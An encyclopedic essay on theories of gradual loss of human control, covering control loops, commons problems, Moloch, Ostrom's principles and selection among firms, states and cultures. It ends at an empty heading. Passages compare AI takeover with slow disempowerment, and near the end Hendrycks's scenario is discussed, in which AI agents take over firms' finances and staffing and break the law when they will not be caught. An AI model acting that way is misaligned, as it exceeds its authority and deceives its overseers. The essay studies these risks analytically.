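# Theories of gradual loss of human control over complex socio-technical systems

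## What it means to lose control gradually

Theories of gradual loss of control try to explain how people can have less and less say over the large systems they live in, such as markets, states, organizations and technologies, without anyone taking that say away. Writers in economics, sociology, political science, safety engineering and the philosophy of technology have proposed such theories for more than a century. AI researchers have added their own since 2019. The fullest version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI could make the loss general and permanent. All these theories concern socio-technical systems, such as financial markets and armies, in which people, rules, organizations and machines can only function together.

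CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff and would rather keep them. But a competitor buys robots and software that make hammers for less, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner replaces everybody at once. The same pressure could also act over ten years, through steps that are each sensible when the firm takes them. Software takes over purchasing because it gets better steel prices than the firm's two buyers did. When the buyers retire, the firm sees no reason to replace them. A few years later the software also chooses whom to hire. Then it begins to propose investments, and after three good years the board stops questioning its proposals. In the tenth year it proposes a new plant that the owner thinks is a mistake. The owner can refuse, but nobody left at the firm has ever negotiated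 a steel contract or planned a plant, the forecasts that might expose the mistake come from the same software, and the firm would lose its customers to the competitor if it spent a year relearning the trade.

### Control as a loop

Human control here means the ability of people, individually or together, to set a system's aims, see what it does and correct it. These three parts form a loop, because correcting the system changes what people see, and what they see may lead them to change its aims. The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener set out in 1948. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to governments, firms and whole populations. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals that would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition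 nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without anyone's intervention.

One account lists four requirements for control. A person or group must be able to set and change goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the system, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the people and parts it relies on must not work against its goals.

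Any of these can fail while the rest work, as cases from Chin and colleagues show. A deadlocked parliament may have accurate reports and obedient officials and still be unable to choose an aim. A bus company that plans its routes from its timetable app's data has an aim and the power to act on it, but the data leave out elderly passengers who never use the app, so it may cut the routes they need. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure decided to launch anyway. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only in office hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours. Two booksellers on Amazon each ran a program that repriced its stock, and together the programs pushed one book above $23 million, a price nobody would pay.

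Chin and colleagues also write control as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it and returns yes or no. Somebody controls goal g if f(g, s) is yes for at least one available system s. By this test, the owner of Hammer Co. still controls the purchase of steel in the tenth year, because the software buys it well. The owner lacks control only over goals that the software does not serve, such as a different plant. A loss of control can therefore stay hidden as long as people want what the system delivers. This is a reason to count the ability to correct the system as part of control in its own right, rather than infer control from results.

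### Four distinctions

Whether "humans" are in control depends on which humans. A delivery driver who steals the load is in full control of the truck, while the company has lost control of its deliveries. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding any single sheep. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control separately for individuals, for coordinated groups such as firms and governments, and for humanity. Humanity is a difficult case because it has no central authority, explicit goals or designed control loop. It has still sometimes acted as if it had such a loop. For example, scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses use through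 programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms on the same day without benefiting any of them.

People can keep the formal right to decide after they have lost the ability to affect the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the example of a person who approves decisions without being able to judge them. Something close to this happened at Starbucks Korea in May 2026, according to Chin and colleagues. The company advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. On paper, the campaign had plenty of human oversight, since seven people had reportedly taken it through four stages of approval. But some reportedly approved it without opening the attachments,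 and none raised the date. The slogan was reportedly added later, without anyone's approval.

Delegation does little harm to control as long as people can take the work back. The payments company Klarna, another of Chin and colleagues' cases, did so. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, taking under two minutes for each, compared with eleven for its staff, and it slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far, and the firm began to hire again. Presumably it could do so because people who knew how to deal with difficult customers were still looking for work. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, described the opposite situation to CBS News, in which people lose a skill they stop practising and nobody can fix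 things when they break. Hammer Co.'s owner has the same right to reverse course as Klarna's chief executive but, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, what matters is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice.

Having influence is also different from getting good results. Voters can have real influence over their country and still steer it into a recession, while a patient in a coma may come to no harm without setting any goals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which a population lives well but has less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which it can no longer secure even basic needs. In the first case, people's welfare depends on the system continuing to provide it, and people without influence have no remedy if it stops. This is a problem even for someone who cares only about welfare and might otherwise see little wrong with relative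 disempowerment.

### When a loss is permanent

Most losses of control are temporary. A driver recovers from a skid, and a party that loses one election can win the next. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and has no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines does not meet this standard, and neither does a temporary handover or even a long interruption. Failure to recover by a given date is not enough either, because recovery may still be possible.

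In one account of gradual loss of control, people transfer important decisions to AI, their influence slowly declines, they lose the means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that firms and ministries are delegating a great deal to AI supports the first step, but does not by itself show that people have lost the means of restoring their influence.

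Two quantities distinguish people's present influence from their long-term prospects. H(t) is how much effective influence people have at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people avoid permanent loss of control, given that some hazardous process is under way. A country under a short spell of emergency rule might have a low H and a high Q. A country that still votes, but has closed every office that could do the work of its automated ministries, might have a high H today and a low Q. Sienicki and Sienicki offer H as shorthand, not as a calibrated scale, and formal measures of influence have been attempted separately.

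The condition is sound, but it depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". Hammer Co. could in principle recruit steel buyers abroad and live through five years of losses. Whether this is a realistic way back depends on how much money the owner is willing to lose, and no definition can settle that in advance. In most actual cases, a loss of control will be more or less difficult to reverse, and calling it "permanent" will be a judgement that it falls at the most difficult end of that range.

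### Slow loss, takeover and concentrated power

The theories that follow share three features. The loss comes in steps, most of them small enough to pass for ordinary business. It arises from how a system works rather than from one actor's plan; neither bookseller, for example, intended to price a book at $23 million. It may also go unnoticed, since people can be getting richer throughout, which Kulveit and colleagues think could mask the change. But nothing in the mechanism prevents people from noticing, and many people at Hammer Co. would have seen the buyers' empty desks.

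Unlike a gradual loss of control, an AI takeover is a seizure of power by AI systems that seek it, and writers usually imagine it as fast and deliberate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, contrasts the sudden loss of control in such accounts with a slow erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. In a takeover, AI systems gain the control that humans lose, but a gradual loss can happen without anyone or anything gaining control. For example, Chin and colleagues describe courts that receive more AI-generated evidence than they can check, because fakes are easy to make and hard to expose. Judges who can no longer tell what happened have lost control of something important.

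Power concentration means that a small group of people gains control over everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI may help such a group while behaving just as its operators intend. In that case, a few people keep control. Everyone else could experience this much as they would a gradual loss, and one may lead to the other. A slow loss might leave a few owners on top, or an ambitious minister might exploit institutions that people had already stopped running themselves. The difference matters mainly for remedies, because finding the plotters helps against a plot but not in a case like Hammer Co., where there are none.

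### What people had to begin with

Nobody has ever controlled a whole economy or culture, so some critics conclude that there is no control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this view from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who consider control a fantasy and hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control.

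The reply works, but if control is only ever partial, anyone who says "we are losing control" has to specify which people are losing it, over which decisions, and since when. People may well have more control now than under an absolute monarchy, even if they have less than in 1970.

People do have influence, which Kulveit and colleagues divide into explicit and implicit. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, for example by voting, striking, boycotting or regulating. Implicit influence comes from a system's need for people's work, taxes, obedience or attention, whether or not they mean to steer anything. Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, state or culture produces what the people in it want. The word "societal" distinguishes this from AI alignment, which means that an AI system does what its developer or user intends. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence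 over the economy, culture and state that results when AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power.

The older theories work with mechanisms that need no AI, and six terms recur in them:

- A commons problem is a situation in which each participant gains by taking more, and all lose when everyone does.
- Selection pressure is the tendency of variants that survive, grow or copy themselves better to become more common, whether or not anyone wants it.
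- Goal displacement is an organization's pursuit of a rule, a measure or its own survival in place of the purpose that its founders gave it.
- Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through the connections of a system until the whole stops working.
- Lock-in is a state in which earlier adoption has made a change of course too costly, even if a better course exists.
- A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens' work very little.

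## When sensible individual choices produce a result nobody wants

In 1833 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted". His answer, which the magazine The Land quotes, was that a farmer has less reason to limit his herd on a common than in his own field. If he puts another cow into his own field, he leaves less grass for the rest of his herd. On a common, the extra cow eats grass that would have fed everybody's cattle, so the farmer gains a whole cow while his other cattle lose only a small part of the grass it eats.

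Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, described the same problem in fisheries. Nobody owns a fish until somebody catches it. As long as boats earn more than they cost to run, more boats arrive, until the average boat only breaks even. The fishery then earns no surplus over the cost of fishing, which economists call rent, although a smaller fleet could have earned a large one. Gordon thought that most complaints about "depletion" and "overexploitation" were about this missing rent. According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), economists usually credit him and Anthony Scott with the first statement of the modern theory.

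The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herder gets the full proceeds of one more animal but shares the damage with everyone else. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin was mainly worried about population growth and thought only coercion could prevent ruin. Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed free choice in a finite world, when earlier economists had already traced the problem to rights of use that exclude nobody. The difference matters for policy because a private owner or a village can exclude people, just as a government can.

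In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin gave a real example. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in the drylands of northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. The owners had divided it into five parts and grazed one part each year, so each part had four years to recover. Outside the fence, where nomads could graze as many animals as they liked, the land was almost bare.

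### The pasture in numbers

Suppose that n herders share a pasture and each decides how many units of grazing to take. After costs, each unit is worth 100 minus the total number of units taken. If the herders take 10 units in all, each unit is worth 90 and together they are worth 900. The best total is 50 units, which are worth 50 each and 2,500 together. Beyond that, more grazing lowers the combined value.

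Let X be the total and x the amount one herder takes. One more unit brings the herder 100 − X. It also lowers the worth of every other unit on the pasture by 1, but the herder loses only on his own x units. He therefore stops when 100 − X equals x. If all n herders reason this way, each takes 100/(n + 1). Nine herders take 10 units each, or 90 in all, so a unit is worth 10 and the whole pasture is worth 900. Each herder earns 100, while an equal share of the best total would have been about 278.

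| Herders | Total taken | Worth in all | Worth to each | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 2 | 67 | 2,222 | 1,111 | 89% |
| 4 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 64% |
| 9 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 36% |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 4% |

The general formula for the last column is 4n/(n + 1)². Its value falls towards zero as n grows, because each herder bears a smaller share of the harm he does. In the limit, the surplus disappears, as in Gordon's fishery.

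Understanding all this doesn't help the herders much. Suppose they agree to share the best total equally, at about 5.6 units each, and eight of them keep their word. The ninth does best by taking 27.8 units. His earnings rise from 278 to 772, while each of the others drops from 278 to 154. In this example, one cheat reduces the pasture's value to the group by only about a fifth, although Hardin wrote that a single "nonangel" spoils a commons for everyone. Most of the damage comes in what Hardin described as a second stage, when the others see they are losing out and begin to take more too.

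The ruin Hardin had in mind is worse than a surplus of zero. The model's costs include the herders' own time, so even the ninety-nine earn roughly what they could earn elsewhere. Physical collapse requires something the model leaves out, such as grass that grows back more slowly once cattle have stripped the soil.

### Similar problems with different cures

With only two herders, a commons can be a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose each herder can take either 25 units or 33. If both take 25, each earns 1,250. If both take 33, each earns 1,122. If only one takes 33, he earns 1,386 and the other earns 1,050. Two neighbours who meet every year can often solve this by themselves, because a herder who was cheated last year can punish the cheat by taking 33 this year. With nine herders this no longer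 works well, because anyone who takes more in revenge also hurts seven people who did nothing wrong. A larger group therefore needs some way to punish one member at a time.

In an arms race, each state spends its own money, rather than depleting a shared resource, to avoid being weaker than its rival. If both double their spending, they are about as safe as before but much poorer. Each might accept a limit if it could be sure that the other was keeping to it, so inspection is a large part of the solution. The limit also has to cover likely substitutes. After the Washington Naval Treaty capped the great powers' battleships in 1922, they soon began to compete in building large cruisers.

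A pure coordination failure is easier to fix, because nobody gains by cheating. Until 3 September 1967, Swedes drove on the left while their neighbours drove on the right. No driver could change this alone, however sensible the change might be. The whole country switched at once that day, after a great deal of preparation. Once drivers expected everybody else to keep right, hardly anyone needed the threat of a fine to do the same.

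People also sometimes confuse commons with public goods, such as emergency radio broadcasts. Both are difficult to keep people from using, but *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* points out that one listener leaves just as much of the broadcast for the next. When one boat catches a fish, there are fewer left for the others. The usual problem with a public good is that everyone waits for someone else to pay for it, which a tax can solve without limiting anyone's use.

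### Alexander's Moloch

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) makes a much more general claim. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for what is wrong with modern civilization. Alexander uses it to mean competition that nobody controls. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, some do, and the rest must follow or fail. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. If the competition is fierce enough, this continues until they have sacrificed every value that doesn't help them compete.

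One of his fourteen examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. This is a pure commons problem, and a fine for polluting would solve it.

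Several of the other examples are commons problems too. Alexander imagines rats that eat up an island's store of nuts because any group that holds back loses out to greedier groups. Members of Congress who serve their own districts at the country's expense similarly deplete a shared resource, the federal budget. Much of the list involves other kinds of problems. Families in which both parents work so that they can outbid other families for houses near good schools are in something like an arms race, since the number of houses stays the same. Alexander thinks that scientists would adopt better statistical methods if all their colleagues did, which makes this largely a coordination failure. His imaginary country where everyone must endure electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses is another coordination failure. Nobody there gains from the rule, and it would end once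 everyone believed that everyone else had stopped enforcing it. Two more examples, the spread of farming and the growth of cancers, depend mainly on which competitors survive and multiply.

His sweatshop example is the most doubtful. A factory owner would like to pay more, but rivals would undercut him. This may be terrible for the workers, but customers get cheaper clothes, so it isn't a result that nobody wants. The pasture model is ambiguous in the same way, because its algebra is also that of Augustin Cournot's 1838 theory of competing sellers, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Nine firms that produce 90 units rather than 50 lose 1,600 in joint profit, but their customers get more goods at a lower price. If the firms agreed to stop at 50, they would be a cartel. The customers of Hammer Co., the invented manufacturer that replaced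 its staff with machines, also got what they wanted. Calling a competitive outcome a trap therefore requires specifying whose losses count.

Alexander lists four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken all four, and he thinks the only lasting escape is a superhuman "gardener" that rules over every competitor and shares human values. His claim is therefore mostly about where competition leads in the long run, which makes it hard to test against present conditions.

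*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) objects that governments are corrupt only up to a point, and that scientists have worked together to expose bad statistics and raise their standards. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. To test this, suppose each of the nine herders cares about every other herder's earnings 5% as much as his own. They then take about 87 units instead of 90, and the pasture is worth 1,165, or 47% of its best possible value, up from 36%. A little kindness therefore helps noticeably, but more than half of the value is still lost. To do better, kindness probably has to work through agreements and rules.

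### Commons that lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for such rules in places where people had shared a resource for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A herder could not easily cheat, since his neighbours knew how much hay he had. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers have shared irrigation water for even longer. They take it in turns, so whoever is next in line has a good reason to watch the farmer who is using it now. Ostrom also studied shared forests and meadows in Japan, as well as failures, including overcrowded fisheries on the Turkish coast. She found that the lasting arrangements had eight features in common:

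1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who get more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. A first offence costs little, and repeated offences cost more.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
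7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, local groups run local matters within a wider organization.

None of these requires private ownership or a central authority that decides how much each person takes. In *Private and Common Property Rights* (2000), Ostrom treats property as a bundle of separate rights. For example, a village may have the right to keep outsiders away even though none of its members has the right to sell the land. In their review, Feeny and colleagues drew on a wider range of cases and similarly concluded that private, state and communal property can each work or fail.

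Evidence from old villages cannot show whether the rules caused the success, because well-run places may be better at making rules. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner therefore ran laboratory experiments, reported in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). In each round, eight students received 25 tokens each and divided them between a safe investment and a shared pool whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. This was the pasture model with different numbers. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but selfish players should put in 64 and earn 39% of the possible surplus, as the formula 4n/(n + 1)² gives for eight users. In some versions the students could talk, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another player.

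| Conditions | Share of the possible surplus | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | – |
| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | – |
| One discussion, with a system of fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with a system of fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion or fines, the students did even worse than theory predicts for selfish players. Talking helped a great deal, although promises weren't binding and standard game theory gives no reason to expect this. Fines without discussion left the groups worse off than no fines, presumably because the players had never agreed on what deserved one. The best result came from a few groups that chose to have fines, and these may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that rejected fines got only 56%. The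 students were also playing only for pocket money.

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the eight principles against a larger body of evidence, drawn from 91 studies. They found the principles well supported, although they split three of them in two. For example, they separated the boundaries of the group from the boundaries of the resource, because a village may know who its members are without knowing how far its groundwater extends. The evidence is fairly strong for pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. But it comes mostly from local communities, and researchers do not choose their cases at random.

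In a 1998 essay, Hardin gave up part of his claim, calling the omission of the word "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" in his original paper. He now wrote that a managed commons might work or fail, but an unmanaged one would end in ruin once people overused it. His encyclopedia entry mentions English pastures that villagers protected by limiting each herder to a fixed number of animals. With this correction, Hardin and Ostrom disagree much less about the facts, but they still differ on how often people can manage a commons without a government forcing them to.

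### Which lessons apply to global races

Hardin thought group size was the main obstacle. He cited the Hutterites, a religious community whose members share their property, and wrote that shame no longer restrains members once a colony approaches 150 people. Many global races have far fewer participants. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and three companies supply most of the language models that businesses use. In the pasture model, three users who don't cooperate at all still get 75% of the best result. Small groups can also meet and talk, which alone made a large difference in laboratory experiments.

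The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging case because the states involved had no authority above them. Hardin had listed the ozone layer among the areas where reform is difficult. But relatively few companies made the harmful chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, which made it costly to stay out. The members had found workable versions of Ostrom's boundaries and penalties.

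In *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, Copeland and Taylor link a country's success in managing a resource to its power to enforce rules, its overcapacity and its incentive to use the resource up. All three factors are also useful for analysing a race. Overcapacity matters in fishing, for example, because when governments limited the season or the total catch, Hardin wrote, fishermen bought more and faster boats to catch their share first. Firms that jointly limit one kind of spending might likewise start competing through another. Enforcement depends on whether the others can see a breach. Törbel's villagers could count cows, but a state may be able to hide a weapons laboratory for years.

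The biggest difference may be the incentive to take everything at once. The users Ostrom studied expected to share the same water or pasture for the rest of their lives, so a small fine for a first offence was enough. If the winner of a race gains a lasting advantage, one serious breach may be enough to win, and a penalty that grows with each offence comes too late. AI laboratories that tried to slow down together would face this problem to the extent that they believed a short lead could be decisive.

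Ostrom's villagers also suffered from their own overuse, and most of them had a say in the rules. In a race among firms, much of the harm may fall on workers, customers or neighbours who have no say. Firms that cooperate well may protect only their own profits, as a cartel does. Competition law also often forbids firms to agree on limits, even when the public would benefit. An agreement on limits therefore usually needs a government's permission and some way for the people harmed to help write it.

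## Selection among states, firms and cultures

The herders in the pasture model overgraze because each of them works out what is profitable. Selection can lead to a similar result even if nobody responds to incentives. Suppose some of a country's hammer makers let software run the business, the others refuse on principle, and no owner ever changes his mind. If the software-run firms grow faster, they will eventually make most of the country's hammers.

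In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that a market can fill up with profitable firms even if none of them knows why it is profitable. He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, as if they had planned their route. If the stations were on a different road, other travellers would get through, even if everyone drove exactly as before.

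### How selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential success). Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that inheritance doesn't require offspring. Next year's version only has to resemble this year's, so a firm that keeps its habits as it grows meets the inheritance condition.

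The geneticist George Price put the idea into an equation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Among the hammer makers, z is 1 for a firm that delegates to machines and 0 for a cautious one. The average, z̄, weighted by firm size, is the delegating firms' share of the industry. A firm grows by a factor of w in a year, so w is 1.05 for 5% growth. The left side is the yearly change in the delegating firms' share times the average growth factor. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term, and it is positive if delegating firms grow faster than cautious ones. The last term, E(w Δz), covers changes inside firms, as when a cautious owner gives in and buys the software. It is zero if no owner changes his mind.

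Suppose that delegating firms start with 10% of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while cautious firms grow by 2%. With two kinds of firm, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between their growth factors, where p is the delegating share. In the first year this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.0027. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.023 gives the increase in the delegating share, which rises from 10% to about 10.26%. The share rises fastest near 50%, where the economy is most mixed, but even there it gains only about 0.7 percentage points a year.

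At the start, cautious firms are together nine times as large as delegating firms. Cautious firms grow by 2% a year and delegating firms by 5%, so delegating firms pass half of the economy after ln 9 / ln(1.05/1.02) years, or about 76. If delegating firms grow by 20% a year instead, this takes about 13.5 years.

| Years | Delegating firms grow 5% | Delegating firms grow 20% | They grow 5%, and 2% of cautious business switches each year |
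|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 36% | 31% |
| 25 | 19% | 87% | 58% |
| 50 | 32% | over 99% | 85% |
| 100 | 67% | over 99% | 99% |

The cautious firms do not shrink in either of the first two cases. After 76 years of 2% growth they are four and a half times their original size, so their staff and owners may not have noticed anything wrong. But their share of the economy has fallen, and with it much of their influence over the economy's direction.

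The last column shows the effect of imitation. If 2% of cautious business switches to delegation each year, the halfway mark comes after about 20 years instead of 76. In the 5% case, the delegating share would never rise if about 3% of delegating business returned to human management each year, as Klarna partly did with its customer service. In the 20% case, 15% would have to return each year. People can therefore easily speed up, slow down or cancel selection by deliberate choice when the growth gap is small, but much less easily when it is large.

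### States

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), used selection to reconcile two views of technology. Determinists think technology shapes society, and their critics think people decide how technologies develop and what they are for. Dafoe argued that each view can be right at a different scale. Over a few decades, a town or a government may have a lot of freedom in how it uses a technology. Over centuries and across continents, military and economic competition constrains the outcome, because societies that organize themselves uncompetitively lose ground to their rivals or copy them.

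Japan is a good example of this. In the seventeenth century its rulers restricted the making of guns, which they could do safely because the country was unified and had no serious enemy nearby. Japan never gave up guns completely, but it stopped keeping pace with foreign weapons for about two centuries. Its isolation left it free to do this until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades it had a conscript army and a modern navy.

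*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) extended the idea to how states work internally. "Anarchy" here means that states have no government above them. When a new technology changes which institutions make a state powerful, competition pushes states towards those institutions, whether or not their people prefer them.

Selection can happen through elimination or imitation. In the eighteenth century, any member of Poland–Lithuania's parliament could block its legislation, which made it hard to raise taxes for an army. The country's three stronger neighbours divided it up between 1772 and 1795. Napoleon crushed Prussia, one of the three, in 1806. Prussia survived and reformed, starting to abolish serfdom the next year and later introducing general conscription. Its reforms also show that competition doesn't always work against ordinary people, since a state that needed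 willing soldiers had a reason to free its serfs.

The modern state may owe its success partly to selection. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over rivals such as leagues of trading cities. Their rulers could standardize weights and measures, which helped trade, and a more rational economy went with a greater capacity to wage war. But a form of government can also spread without outcompeting its rivals everywhere. According to Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation*, the European state first displaced its rivals in Europe and was then transplanted to the rest of the world, where states formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure.

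Competition doesn't always push states in the same direction either. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, it tends to produce large centralized states where states are densely packed, and large but decentralized empires where they are sparse. The paper also questions the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that the cost of war made rulers extract more from their subjects, since rulers facing rivals at home would want as many resources as possible anyway. If so, domestic politics may account for some of the effects attributed to foreign competition.

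There is better evidence for imitation than for elimination. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. The proposed reason is that leaders who feared attack or coercion did more to speed adoption. Competition here acts through leaders' choices, so its effect belongs mainly in the last term of the Price equation. Elimination has become rare. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest hardly ever eliminated a state after 1945. A country that declines to automate its ministries today would probably lose influence rather than disappear, although a large enough military disadvantage could change that.

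### Cultures

A habit or belief can spread even if it harms the people who hold it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explained why in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). Genes pass from parents to children, so a gene that prevents people from having children soon disappears. Ideas also pass from teachers, employers and celebrities to people who are not their children. A preference for a small family can therefore spread, because people with few children have more time to become teachers or managers, and others may then copy their preference.

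Host survival limits this process, because an idea lasts only if each carrier, on average, passes it on to at least one other person before dying or giving it up. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States, could gain members only through conversion and adoption. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, but recruitment later dwindled, and almost none are left today. An idea that spreads quickly can do enormous damage before it reaches such a limit. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which led its followers into a war that killed millions of the Germans they claimed to serve.

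Selection also acts on whole cultures. In the past, a village or tribe whose customs left it hungry or defenceless might starve, lose a war or adopt its neighbours' customs. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that this selection has weakened. Many small cultures living close to subsistence have given way to a few very large ones, which are rich and peaceful enough to survive serious mistakes and whose elites increasingly share the same values. Meanwhile, activists and fashions change those values faster than before. Hanson therefore expects cultures to drift into harmful habits, and he considers birth rates too low to replace the population the clearest sign of this drift.

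In terms of the Price equation, Hanson thinks the selection term has shrunk while the changes inside cultures have grown. When selection is weak, people are freer to choose, but little stops them from choosing badly. Dafoe's theory describes almost the opposite danger, in which strong selection may cause people to lose whatever they value that doesn't help them compete.

The fall in birth rates only partly supports Hanson. In France, the decline began in the eighteenth century, when Europe still had a great variety of local cultures and frequent war and hunger. Selection among cultures has also continued. The Amish in North America number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be about 100 million of them in 160 years. Hanson expects such groups to eventually predominate. But this selection is so slow that ordinary changes of mind could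 easily outweigh it, as in the model with a small growth gap.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more hopeful account of why selection matters less. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarize his view that people increasingly design their culture by codifying laws, standardizing languages and improving musical instruments, whereas their ancestors mostly copied what they found. Design can replace selection only if the designers notice when a custom does harm. Legislators can repeal a bad law after a year or two, but it may take generations to find out what a change in family life has done. Both accounts also assume that culture needs human hosts, which may no longer be true if AI systems produce and pass on much of it.

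### Agents of the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied selection to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people exist as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work better, until the economy is rich and complex but no one in it is conscious. In another, agents that spend all their resources on work and making more copies multiply faster than those that spend some on friendship, art and play, and come to dominate the population.

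Bostrom presented these as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought that if such a process began, the only remedy might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. It could change which agents prosper, for example by taxing those that do nothing but multiply. It would have to exist before other agents became too strong to control. The singleton resembles Alexander's "gardener" and carries the same danger, since everything would depend on who runs it.

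Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection will act on AI systems much sooner. He expects companies to use many kinds of AI agents with different goals and limits. New agents will inherit code, data and methods from old ones, and firms will copy whatever works for their competitors. In one of his examples, a company's AI writes good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company then finds it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign, and later gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

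He expects the most successful agents to be "selfish". An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also commit a crime when that would benefit it. This gives it an advantage only if others treat the two agents the same. A bank may well trust the law-abiding agent with larger jobs, just as it prefers honest cashiers.

"Selfish" also has an unusually broad meaning here. Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish when the AI takes over a task and a person loses a job, even if nothing in the system resembles a selfish intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, so even a perfectly obedient purchasing program could be selfish.

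### Wild or domesticated?

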